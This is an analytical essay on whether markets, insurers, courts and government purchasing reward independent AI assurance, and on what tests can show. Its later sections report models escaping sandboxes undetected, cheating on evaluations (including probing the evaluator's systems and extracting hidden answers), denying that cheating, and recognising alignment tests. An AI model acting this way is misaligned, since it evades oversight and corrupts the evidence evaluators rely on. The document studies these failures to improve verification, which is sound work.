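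Much of the total has little to do with independent checks. DSIT's definition includes consulting, training and software tools, which a developer can buy without letting an outsider verify anything. Some of the spending is also compulsory. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, and paying for one to comply with the law does not show that a vendor's customers prefer audited products.

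DSIT did find a commercial motive for assurance, as most organisations that buy it want to protect their reputations. Avoiding a scandal can be worth a lot of money, but this rewards companies for preventing failures the public would notice, which may not include many of the risks a thorough verifier would look for. The 35 members of the public in DSIT's focus groups worried about a limited range of risks, and DSIT concluded that consumers' buying decisions give businesses no clear signal about which risks matter most. Participants looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a quality mark, and wanted more detail about assurance only for high-risk uses.

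### Why demand is weak

Organisations that want a larger assurance industry agree that it has too few customers. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, published in March 2026, concludes that demand for independent assurance does not reflect its value, and that existing demand comes from regulation, liability or market expectations. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, attributes the low demand to unclear regulatory expectations, limited awareness of what independent assurance offers, fear of exposing proprietary systems, and limited knowledge of the risks of newer systems. Customers request monitoring after deployment less than any other assurance service, although it would show them the most about how a system behaves when they use it.

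Pratt thinks that deployers do care about risk and that the assurance industry is immature. That may be right, since buyers who lack independent evidence about AI products have had little chance to show what they would pay for it. But a deployer that cares about risk and finds no verifier worth hiring buys nothing, just like one that doesn't care. If immaturity is the explanation, demand should grow as verifiers improve, even without new laws.

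Many people in the field do not seem to be counting on buyers to reward verified systems. Partnership on AI and Britain's National Physical Laboratory ran a workshop on assurance at a standards conference in Glasgow in March 2026 and asked attendees which measures would do most to increase demand. Of the 76 who responded, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, through registers of AI uses and systems for reporting incidents. Fewer chose promoting insurance or giving legal protection to assured systems. When asked about gaps in the field, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest. Pratt attributes low demand largely to a lack of market incentives.

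The poll was small, with a gap of about four people between legislation and transparency, and the attendees were interested enough in assurance to come to a workshop about it. Some would presumably gain from laws that forced companies to buy their services. Still, they are well placed to know whether customers are coming forward, and sellers don't usually understate demand for their services.

Interviews give a more hopeful picture of what could motivate buyers. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. The study was a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. It appeared in July 2025, when governments were moving away from regulating AI, and the interviewees generally doubted that they could rely on regulation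 alone to build the profession.

Several interviewees described commercial reasons for a company to seek assurance voluntarily. Large companies worry about their legal exposure when they adopt AI, and outside evidence can make the decision easier. One interviewee said that audited AI performs better, which would give buyers a reason to want it unrelated to safety. Another, at a multinational consultancy, had asked a company the consultancy worked with to get certified. The process was "very intensive", but afterwards the company could also do business with many of the consultancy's competitors.

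That last story is the closest thing in the interviews to evidence of higher sales, but it is a single case with no figures, told by the customer that had insisted on the certificate. It does suggest how certification might be rewarded in sales between businesses, where a few customers who demand it can make it worthwhile for a supplier even if most buyers ignore it.

Two interviewees thought companies had too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation and liability. One, who worked on certifying AI audits, thought the most straightforward route was to make audits compulsory, and suggested annual audits from 2027, which would have given the industry about two years to prepare. On this view, annual checks give a company a reason to keep its work in order. Groves and colleagues expect market incentives to drive much of the adoption while regulation remains patchy, but they acknowledge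 that these incentives may be too weak or too diffuse, and that demand for third-party assurance has lagged behind supply.

A mandate that every developer pass an audit would give verifiers plenty of work, but buyers might still be unwilling to pay more for systems from developers that went beyond the minimum.

### Restaurant grades and crash tests

Other markets show that buyers can respond to a verifier's findings. The best-known evidence comes from Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began giving restaurants a card with a hygiene grade of A, B or C to display in the window. Inspectors were already scoring restaurants, but customers rarely saw the scores. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared restaurants' revenue before and after the cards appeared. Where display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with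 a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores also improved.

AI lacks this kind of evidence, which records what customers spent. A 5.7% gain could easily repay a restaurant for cleaning its kitchen more often, but it might not repay an AI developer for a long programme of safety research.

Better grades may not have made diners safer. Jin and Leslie also found that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning after the cards appeared. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, traced that drop to a regional salmonella outbreak that had inflated the figures from before the cards, and found no sign that grading reduced illness. Customers can evidently reward a grade even if it doesn't measure what they care about.

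There is good evidence that car buyers pay for safety, but it doesn't show whether they respond to safety ratings. Atkinson and Halvorsen (1990), in *The Valuation of Risks to Life*, compared the prices of 112 car models from 1978 with their records of fatal accidents. Buyers paid more for safer cars, equivalent to about $3.4 million (in 1986 dollars) for each death avoided. The American government didn't publish crash-test results until 1979, so these buyers must have judged safety in some other way. Since 2007, new cars in the United States have carried their crash-test stars on the window sticker.

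Groves and colleagues argue that safety can give a company a competitive advantage, citing Volvo, which they say has built its market share on safety. They give no sales figures. A Volvo engineer designed the three-point seatbelt in 1959, and the company ran crash tests to demonstrate its benefits and let other manufacturers use the patent. The example also depends heavily on the law. Britain made manufacturers fit seatbelts from 1965 but did not make drivers wear them until 1983.

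Restaurant grades and crash-test stars give buyers one simple score, an advantage that AI certificates mostly lack. American frontal crash ratings are comparable only between cars of similar weight, but a family choosing between two small cars can still use them. AI systems have many benchmark scores and no agreed measure of overall safety. A score for one use, such as summarising hospital letters, would be more realistic than a score for a general-purpose model that thousands of companies use in different ways.

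The product also has to stay much the same after the test. A car's structure rarely changes within a model year, and restaurant inspectors come back regularly. AI products often don't meet this condition, because a vendor can replace the underlying model at any time.

Display is the easiest of these conditions to meet for AI. A chatbot's maker could put a label on the page where people use it, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests. Groves and colleagues cite a June 2025 news report that Microsoft would rank the AI models it sells through its cloud service by safety, which would let business customers compare them when choosing. But an AI developer can usually keep a poor result private, whereas Los Angeles restaurants had to post even a C grade in the window wherever display was compulsory.

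Diners and drivers were also paying to protect themselves, so their behaviour is a poor guide to whether buyers of AI would pay to protect strangers.

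## Insurance, liability and public purchasing as sources of reward

An insurer that covers a company's liability has a reason to care whether the company harms outsiders, because the insurer pays the compensation. Courts can give the company the same reason by holding it liable, and governments can choose suppliers on grounds that a private buyer would ignore. Any of the three might therefore reward a careful developer even if ordinary customers pay nothing extra for care.

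### How an insurer could pay for care

Suppose the company that sells the hospital its letter-summarising tool wants insurance against claims from patients. The insurer first asks for evidence, such as a completed questionnaire, the vendor's own test results or an independent audit. It uses this to estimate how frequent and how large claims will be. Then it decides whether to offer cover, at what premium and up to what limit, and it may add conditions, such as having a doctor check each summary. If a patient wins a claim, the insurer pays up to the limit, unless the vendor broke the conditions. Over time, the insurer learns which precautions went with fewer claims and adjusts its questions and prices.

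An audit can save a vendor money by lowering its insurance premium. In this invented example, an insurer expects 5% of unaudited vendors to face a claim each year, at an average cost of $1 million. It adds 40% to expected claim costs to cover its expenses and profit. An audit costs $30,000 a year. If the insurer fully trusts the audit, it estimates a 2% chance of a claim for a vendor that passes. If it has doubts, it estimates 3.5%.

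| | No audit | Trusted audit | Doubtful audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim in a year | 5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Expected claims | $50,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Premium | $70,000 | $28,000 | $49,000 |
| Saving on the premium | – | $42,000 | $21,000 |
| Saving after paying for the audit | – | $12,000 | −$9,000 |

A vendor that is already careful gains $12,000 from a trusted audit and loses $9,000 on a doubtful one, although its tool is equally safe in both cases. A careless vendor also has to pay for the improvements it needs to pass. If those cost $20,000 a year, even the trusted audit leaves it $8,000 worse off, so the discount alone would not be enough reason to change. Larger vendors gain more, since much of an audit's cost is fixed. The discount also reflects only what the insurer expects to pay, so the vendor gets no discount for preventing harm above the policy's limit or harm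 for which nobody sues.

Insurers can give vendors a much stronger incentive to be audited by refusing to cover unaudited ones than by offering audited ones a discount. If a hospital buys only from insured vendors, and insurers accept only audited ones, the audit is worth the vendor's entire profit from the hospital. Business customers routinely turn away suppliers that cannot prove they are insured, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers for AI, funded the work.

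### Exclusions and new policies in 2026

Most business insurance policies predate the rapid spread of generative AI and do not mention it, so they may cover harm from AI by default. Insurers call this "silent" cover. More than 90% of their exposure to AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) may sit in such policies, according to a July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products (PYMNTS, *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*).

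Insurers now have standard wording for removing this cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI as a machine-learning system or model that can create content or responses, including text and code (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). A system that summarises hospital letters would fit that definition. Of the two narrower forms, one excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the other applies to cover for products and completed work (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

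The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion, for policies that cover directors and professional errors, that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a company could lose its cover because a claimant's lawyer mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

It is unclear how many policies have changed. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and cites an April news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests. But an insurer can file for an exclusion and never use it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its own, according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*. In July a Verisk executive who helped write the standard forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

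Other insurers are selling cover for AI explicitly. Since 2018 Munich Re has offered a policy that pays out when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla, a specialist backed by insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, covers errors and invented information up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. CFC began adding AI cover to its existing policies in June 2026 and extended it to intellectual property in September (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). The newest products focus on AI agents. In November Cowbell announced a policy for American businesses whose agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*). A start-up called Harbor wants to monitor every agent a client runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, 2026,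 *AI exclusions are spreading*).

These products cover different risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat. It found that insurers were dividing the market by type of harm, with Munich Re, for example, concentrating on declines in AI performance and Coalition on deepfakes. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, so it shows what they advertise rather than which claims they would pay.

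The market for dedicated AI insurance is still tiny. Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, calls its total premiums "immaterial" in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. The largest developers cannot buy nearly as much cover as they might need. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case.

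### Insurers that use audit results

AIUC comes closest to rewarding verification directly. According to Fortune (2025), it launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. The company told Reinsurance News that the cost and availability of its cover depend directly on audit results, with better terms for safer systems. Customers must be certified against its own standard, AIUC-1, and third parties repeat the evaluations every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generation software, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

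Some other insurers require evidence. QBE covers fines under the European Union's AI Act only for companies that can demonstrate compliance with its governance rules, according to *The coverage gap*. Munich Re itself evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance. Reinsurance News reports that a joint policy from Armilla and the insurer Chaucer includes certification of the customer's AI model.

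None of these insurers appears to have published how much a good audit result lowers the premium, so outsiders can't tell whether the saving covers the cost of the audit. Proeve has seen no public demonstration of how test results predict the frequency and size of claims. Technology companies can also buy ordinary professional cover with an AI clause added. Insurers price this cover by revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, so a vendor that buys it saves nothing by passing an audit.

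Proeve also objects that an evaluation is no longer independent when the evaluator sells the insurance. But an insurer that passes unsafe systems has to pay the resulting claims, a penalty that most certifiers do not face. AIUC faces this penalty less directly because the established insurer Beazley underwrites its policies. Lenient certification would presumably cost Beazley money first and later lead it to stop backing AIUC.

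### The case for insurers as private regulators

Supporters of AI insurance expect it to do more than reward individual audits. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that insurers can correct weak incentives across the whole industry. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC but did the research before joining. Trout compares AI insurance to fire insurance. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours but has little reason to count that benefit. An insurer that covers most of the street pays fewer claims when fires do not spread, so it will push for brick. Similarly, when a developer pays for safety research, much of the benefit goes to its rivals. An insurer that covers several developers would keep more of that benefit.

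Insurers paid for standards and certification when electricity brought new fire hazards, and for crash-test ratings when car ownership surged after the Second World War. In the 1910s American states made employers liable for injuries at work, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery would have caused some of that fall anyway, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed.

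Trout thinks insurers could set sensible prices even with few past losses to go on. By the 1970s nuclear insurers had estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be roughly the right scale, while the American government estimated one for every 20,000 years. AI risk should be easier to estimate, because insurers can deliberately attack a live system to see how it fails ("red-teaming"), which nobody can do cheaply with a nuclear plant.

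Trout thinks even crude insurance pricing could slow a reckless industry. If premiums rise with a system's number of users, developers bear more of the cost of deploying it widely. But a careful developer would pay the same premium as a careless one with a similar number of users, so this pricing would not make responsible development more profitable than careless development.

### What insurers cannot see or afford

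Cyber insurance gives reasons to doubt that insurance will reward responsible development. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that it did little to make policyholders more secure. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers could not tell how often attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods, and an unexpected wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

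Insurers also struggled to tell which customers were well protected. They relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and an insurer that insisted on a proper inspection risked losing customers to one that did not. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry. In the example above, careful and careless vendors would pay the same premium, with no discount to cover the cost of an audit. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risks to be even harder to assess, because AI failures are more varied and there is less agreement about which safeguards work.

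Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved, since they now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as a second login check. Proeve doubts that scanning will work as well for AI, because an outside scan of a company's chatbot cannot show which payments its agents may approve or what happens when they make a mistake. Insurers may also have a reason not to look for weaknesses. Proeve learned at a cyber insurance firm that an insurer can itself face claims if it finds one and fails to act.

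Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re considers current AI benchmarks unfit for setting premiums. Benchmarks measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, but insurers need to know how often it fails in use, how severe the failures are, and whether the same failure would affect many customers at once.

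These are largely problems of verification, which makes it hard for insurers to create the demand that verifiers lack. Partnership on AI concludes that insurance will eventually bring verifiers more business, but that insurers first need a better-developed assurance sector. It warns that insurance "is not a ready-made lever" for increasing the use of assurance. Insurance and assurance could still grow together. An insurer might start by covering one narrow use of AI, such as summarising letters, collect claims data for a few years and then learn which audit results predicted claims.

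Insurers most fear losses that hit many customers at once, and better audits of individual vendors would not prevent them. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 vendors from the earlier example, each with a 2% chance of a $1 million claim and a premium of $28,000. It collects $28 million a year and expects to pay $20 million. If the vendors' failures are unrelated, it will rarely pay more than $35 million. Now suppose they all use the same language model, and the only risk is a fault in it that would hit every vendor at once. The expected payout is still $20 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of fifty. Auditing each vendor's own software would do little to reduce that risk, so someone would have to examine the shared model.

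Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has made the same point about real insurers, saying they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. But the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies were already paying some claims and a dedicated market would develop, as one had for cyberattacks.

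Their prediction is most plausible for ordinary errors. An essay in Noema argues that once the damages from a catastrophe exceed what the developer and its insurer can pay, the developer has no financial reason to prevent even greater harm. Trout proposes that developers form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. Each member would then have a financial reason to watch the others. AIUC's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that a mutual might need support from catastrophe bonds and governments. CSIS reports that the plan starts with roughly $500 million of private cover, with an industry fund in the low tens of billions above it.

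### Audits as evidence of reasonable care

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so it has no reason to reward a developer for preventing harm that the developer would not have to pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans, therefore says that insurance "likely will not work without liability". Even without an insurer, liability can reward verification if an audit helps a company defend itself in court.

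In a negligence case, the injured person usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Courts often compare the defendant's conduct with normal practice in the trade, which published standards help to establish. AI has few settled practices to compare against. Suppose a patient sues a hospital because an AI tool's summary of a letter left out a drug. The hospital could show that an independent verifier had tested the tool for such omissions on similar letters, and that it had followed the verifier's advice about when a doctor should read the original. The patient could still win, but would find it harder to argue that the hospital had ignored an obvious danger.

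This evidence is worth most to whoever bears the liability, which is often not the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other large developers offer similar terms. The cap has an exception for intellectual property claims but not for injuries. The hospital or its vendor therefore carries most of the risk from a bad summary, and the developer gains from an audit only if one of them will pay more for a model that is easier to defend in court.

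An audit can also protect a company with weak practices from liability. Suppose a vendor has a 5% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, and a court would find it negligent in 80% of such cases. Its expected liability is $40,000 a year. If courts give a certificate enough weight to lower the 80% to 40%, the vendor saves $20,000 a year while just as many patients are hurt. It could save the same amount by halving the chance of harm, but that might cost far more than the certificate.

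Courts can guard against this by asking what the auditor examined. American courts do not treat common practice as a complete defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time. A court taking a similar view of AI would give little weight to a certificate for management procedures in a case about missing drug names. Legislatures can also define in advance how much weight verification carries in civil cases, as Connecticut has for verification under a pilot scheme.

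The threat of a lawsuit can discourage companies from looking for problems, because an audit that finds a fault becomes evidence against a company that does not fix it. Schwarcz and Wolff write that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place during an attack. The lack of a record may have limited the customer's liability, but it also stopped insurers from learning which safeguards worked. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers will likewise manage lawsuits instead of reducing risk.

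Trout acknowledges this danger and proposes two remedies. Developers would have to disclose more about their safeguards, and they would be liable for certain catastrophes even if they had not been careless. Under the second rule, a certificate showing that a developer took care would not protect it from liability, so the developer would benefit from an audit only if the audit helped it prevent harm or get cheaper insurance.

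### Government purchasing

Governments can pay for protections that benefit the public even when the department buying the system gains nothing from them. They can refuse to buy systems that lack independent evidence, or give bidders extra points for it. Partnership on AI recommends both, according to Wahl's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (2026). Purchasing rules would take account of independent assurance now and make it a condition of eligibility as the market matures. Wahl, who works for Armilla, calls purchasing rules an underused tool and names no government that already requires independent assurance for AI systems.

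Computer security offers a precedent. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers to hold a certificate called Cyber Essentials for some contracts that involve personal information. A supplier that wants those contracts has to get the certificate, even if its private customers don't value it.

In a points system, the reward depends on the weight the buyer gives verification. Suppose a tender has 100 points, with 60 for price and 5 for independent evidence of safety. The cheapest bidder gets all 60 price points, and a bidder that charges 10% more gets 60 divided by 1.1. If two bids are otherwise equal, the 5 points let a verified vendor charge about 9% more than an unverified rival and still win. On a $500,000 contract, that is about $45,000, enough to pay for the $30,000 audit in the earlier example. On a $200,000 contract, it is only $18,000, so a small vendor would need to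 win more than one such contract with the same audit to cover its cost. If the evidence earned only 2 points, the verified vendor could charge only about 3% more.

A fixed audit requirement is simpler than awarding points for audits when scoring bids, but a vendor gains nothing by exceeding it. Points can reward a more thorough audit if the officials who award them can recognise one. If they give the same 5 points for any certificate, vendors will choose the cheapest.

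## What tests can establish about an AI system

Officials who give bidders points for safety, and insurers who offer discounts for it, need a verifier that can measure safety. The argument's third premise is that verifiers can do this, and it holds much better for some kinds of safety than for others.

### Turning "safe" into a testable claim

A testable claim specifies a system, a setting, a measure and a threshold. Nobody can test whether the hospital's letter-summarising tool is "safe", because the word does not define what would count as a failure. The vendor might instead claim that when version 4.2 of its tool summarises typed referral letters to the hospital's heart clinic, it leaves out a current prescription in fewer than 1% of letters. A verifier could disprove this. If the claim left out the version, the vendor could test one language model and sell another, and if it left out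 the setting, nobody would know whether handwritten letters counted.

The choice of measure can hide the failures that matter most. If 5% of chest X-rays show an abnormality, a tool that labels every X-ray normal is 95% accurate but misses every patient who needs attention. When the testing company Resaro evaluated a tool for picking out abnormal X-rays, it therefore examined missed abnormalities and false alarms separately, and compared the tool with a practising radiologist.

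One set of results can also produce very different figures, depending on whether refusals are counted. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests in which researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). But it refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in only about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is the better guide to the strength of the sandbox and its alarm, while the 16% figure is closer to how often this model would escape undetected if someone told it to.

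People also have to agree on what they want to measure. In May 2026 Partnership on AI and Resaro described six difficulties in testing AI systems, and three of them concern this step. First, people use the same word differently. An engineer asked for "explainability" may produce an image showing which parts of the input influenced the result, while a manager wants reasons to give the person affected. Second, even an agreed goal needs a different measure for each kind of system. To assess fairness, testers might check whether a chatbot uses biased language, or whether an image-analysis system has similar error rates for different groups. Third, someone has to decide what is good enough for each use, since a medical transcription tool must make fewer errors than one that takes meeting notes.

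Three difficulties remain: benchmark results often do not carry over to real use, tests tailored to one buyer are slow and expensive, and developers may believe that work on trustworthiness reduces performance.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a verifier runs the tool on 300 letters and doctors find no missing drugs. The tool may still fail sometimes. If it failed on 1% of letters, its chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make that chance even smaller. Statisticians therefore put the "95% upper bound" on the failure rate at about 1%.

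For n trials without a failure, the upper bound is the failure rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 100 |
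| 300,000 | about 0.001% | 1 |

A claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 uses needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If a doctor takes five minutes to check each letter's summary, checking 300 takes 25 hours and checking 300,000 takes about 14 years of full-time work. One failure makes the claim harder to support, since one missing drug in 300 letters raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

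Software could check the summaries much faster, but its errors would weaken the result. If the software overlooks half of the missing drugs, a clean run of 300 summaries supports only the claim that the error rate is below 2%. Verifiers may also have little time before a release. Some testers of frontier models said they were getting far less time to study them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

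A verifier that only has to tell careful systems from careless ones may need far fewer trials. In the invented market used earlier, a test had to catch at least seven in eight careless systems and wrongly fail at most one in eight careful ones. Suppose a careful tool omits a drug from 1% of letters and a careless one from 3%. A verifier that requires 69 clean letters in a row catches about seven in eight careless tools, but also fails half of the careful ones. If it tests 255 letters and allows up to four omissions, it catches 88% of the careless tools and passes 89% of the careful ones.

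That test is affordable, and a vendor could earn back its cost. But the number of trials needed grows as failures become rarer. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from 3 in 100,000 with the same accuracy would take about 255,000 letters. Developers can therefore earn rewards through testing for preventing common failures long before they can for preventing rare disasters.

### Why real trials are worth less than they seem

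These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 letters come from 30 doctors, each with their own template, and the tool's success depends mostly on the template. The verifier then learns little more than it would from 30 letters, and the upper bound is nearer 10% than 1%. Similarly, a verifier that asks a chatbot the same question 300 times learns how consistently the chatbot answers that question, but not how it handles others.

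The test letters also have to resemble the letters the tool will process in use. If 10% of the hospital's letters are handwritten and the test includes none, the tool could make no errors on the test and still fail on half of the handwritten letters, or 5% of all letters. Drawing the test letters at random from the hospital's files would fix this, at least until the letters changed, for example because a new clinic opened or doctors began prescribing a new drug.

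Testing an AI system on samples of ordinary use cannot predict what happens when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. A system that answers a million routine questions safely could still give a dangerous answer to a criminal who tries a hundred tricks and needs only one to work. To assess this kind of risk, a verifier can hire skilled attackers and report how much time, money and access they needed. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't provide a failure rate, and a better attacker may succeed the following week.

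### When a good score measures the wrong thing

A test has construct validity if it measures the property its name refers to. A model may do very well on a medical exam without being good at working out what to ask a confused patient, so the exam would be a valid test of medical knowledge but not of fitness to replace a doctor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect both construct validity and ecological validity, which means that test conditions resemble those of real use.

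Contamination occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. Suppose 40% of a benchmark's questions and answers were on a website that the developer used for training data. A model that can answer 60% of such questions without having seen them, but has memorised all the leaked answers, will score 76%. Verifiers can keep their questions secret, but each test on the developer's own servers gives the developer a chance to see them.

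Models can also find answers during the test itself. In AISI's hacking tests, a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating attempted it. Some searched the internet for solutions or attacked the machine they were running on. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI checked five models and that the more capable ones did not cheat more often.

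A model that cheats on a test may get credit for a skill it lacks. In June 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR found cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted it. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

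When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and knows of no cheating that it missed in its published results. It cannot rule this out, because a successful deception would go unnoticed. Its automated monitor may also miss some attempts, so AISI treats its counts as minimums.

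Developers may also improve a product's score without improving the product. Partnership on AI and Resaro cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. This can happen without any dishonesty. If a vendor builds 20 versions of a tool, each with a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes, and the vendor will submit that one. A verifier can guard against this by retesting that version on new material, where its chance of passing by luck is again only 10%.

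Even an honestly run, uncontaminated benchmark may be too easy. Partnership on AI and Resaro give the example of a medical transcription tool that developers tested on studio-quality recordings. In a clinic, the tool has to handle accents, background noise and people who interrupt one another. Testing under conditions like those in the clinic fixes this, but it costs more and gives results that are harder to compare.

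### Testing a legal research tool

Resaro sells tailored testing of this kind, using its AI Solutions Quality Index. For each use, the company and its client choose about fifteen quality indicators, and automated tests grade the system from A to E on each. The index gives no overall score, because a high mark for accuracy could hide a low one for security. Resaro wants to make this cheaper than a fully custom evaluation by reusing indicators between clients, and is preparing the method for adoption as a European standard.

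One client runs a legal research service. Its users ask a question in ordinary language, the system searches a collection of national laws and court decisions, and a language model writes an answer from what the search finds. Resaro tested three things:

- **Accuracy**, using two measures. "Correctness" was the share of points in a reference answer that also appeared in the system's answer. "Faithfulness" was the share of points in the system's answer that the retrieved documents supported.
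- **Protection of confidential information**, measured by how often attempts to extract it succeeded. One target was the system's hidden instructions.
- **Consistency**, tested by repeating questions exactly and then with typing errors, synonyms or a different tone, to see whether the legal conclusions changed.

The system scored highly for faithfulness but often failed to find the most relevant documents. Suppose the reference answer contains ten points and the system's answer contains six, all supported by its documents, but only four of those six are in the reference answer. Faithfulness is then 100% and correctness is 40%. A lawyer who checked every citation would find no errors but could still miss a decisive ruling that the answer left out.

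From this finding, the client's engineers learned that they should improve the search rather than the language model. A single accuracy score would not have distinguished search errors from language model errors. The case also shows how testers can look for the failures a particular group of users would care about.

The case is weaker as evidence for other buyers. Resaro does not report scores or the number of questions, so nobody else can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate or compare this service with a competitor. It also does not report how the service performed after the engineers' repairs. Resaro chose the case from its own work and has a commercial interest in showing that its method works.

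### Models that suspect a test

A legal research tool is unlikely to search more carefully when Resaro tests it. The most capable general-purpose models, however, often recognise that they may be in a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless in the test and behave differently after release.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful tendency. A harmless model would always pass the evaluator's tests, and a harmful one that did not suspect a test would pass one time in five. A pass would then lower the evaluator's estimate from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose that a harmful model has a 96% chance of spotting the tests and always behaves well when it does. It would pass almost 97% of the time, so a pass would lower the estimate only to 9.7%.

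The 96% in the example comes from AISI's December 2026 findings, but the rest is invented. AISI found that in 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), as 凤凰网 also reported. Other companies' models have the same problem. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found Chinese models could tell when someone was testing them.

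Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of runs, so this test gives little evidence about how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. Only 4% of runs are left to examine, and those may be unusual in other ways. The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, that it would behave badly otherwise, or that it can tell tests from real work. If it raised the possibility just as often in real tasks, its behaviour in tests could still be a good guide to its behaviour in use.

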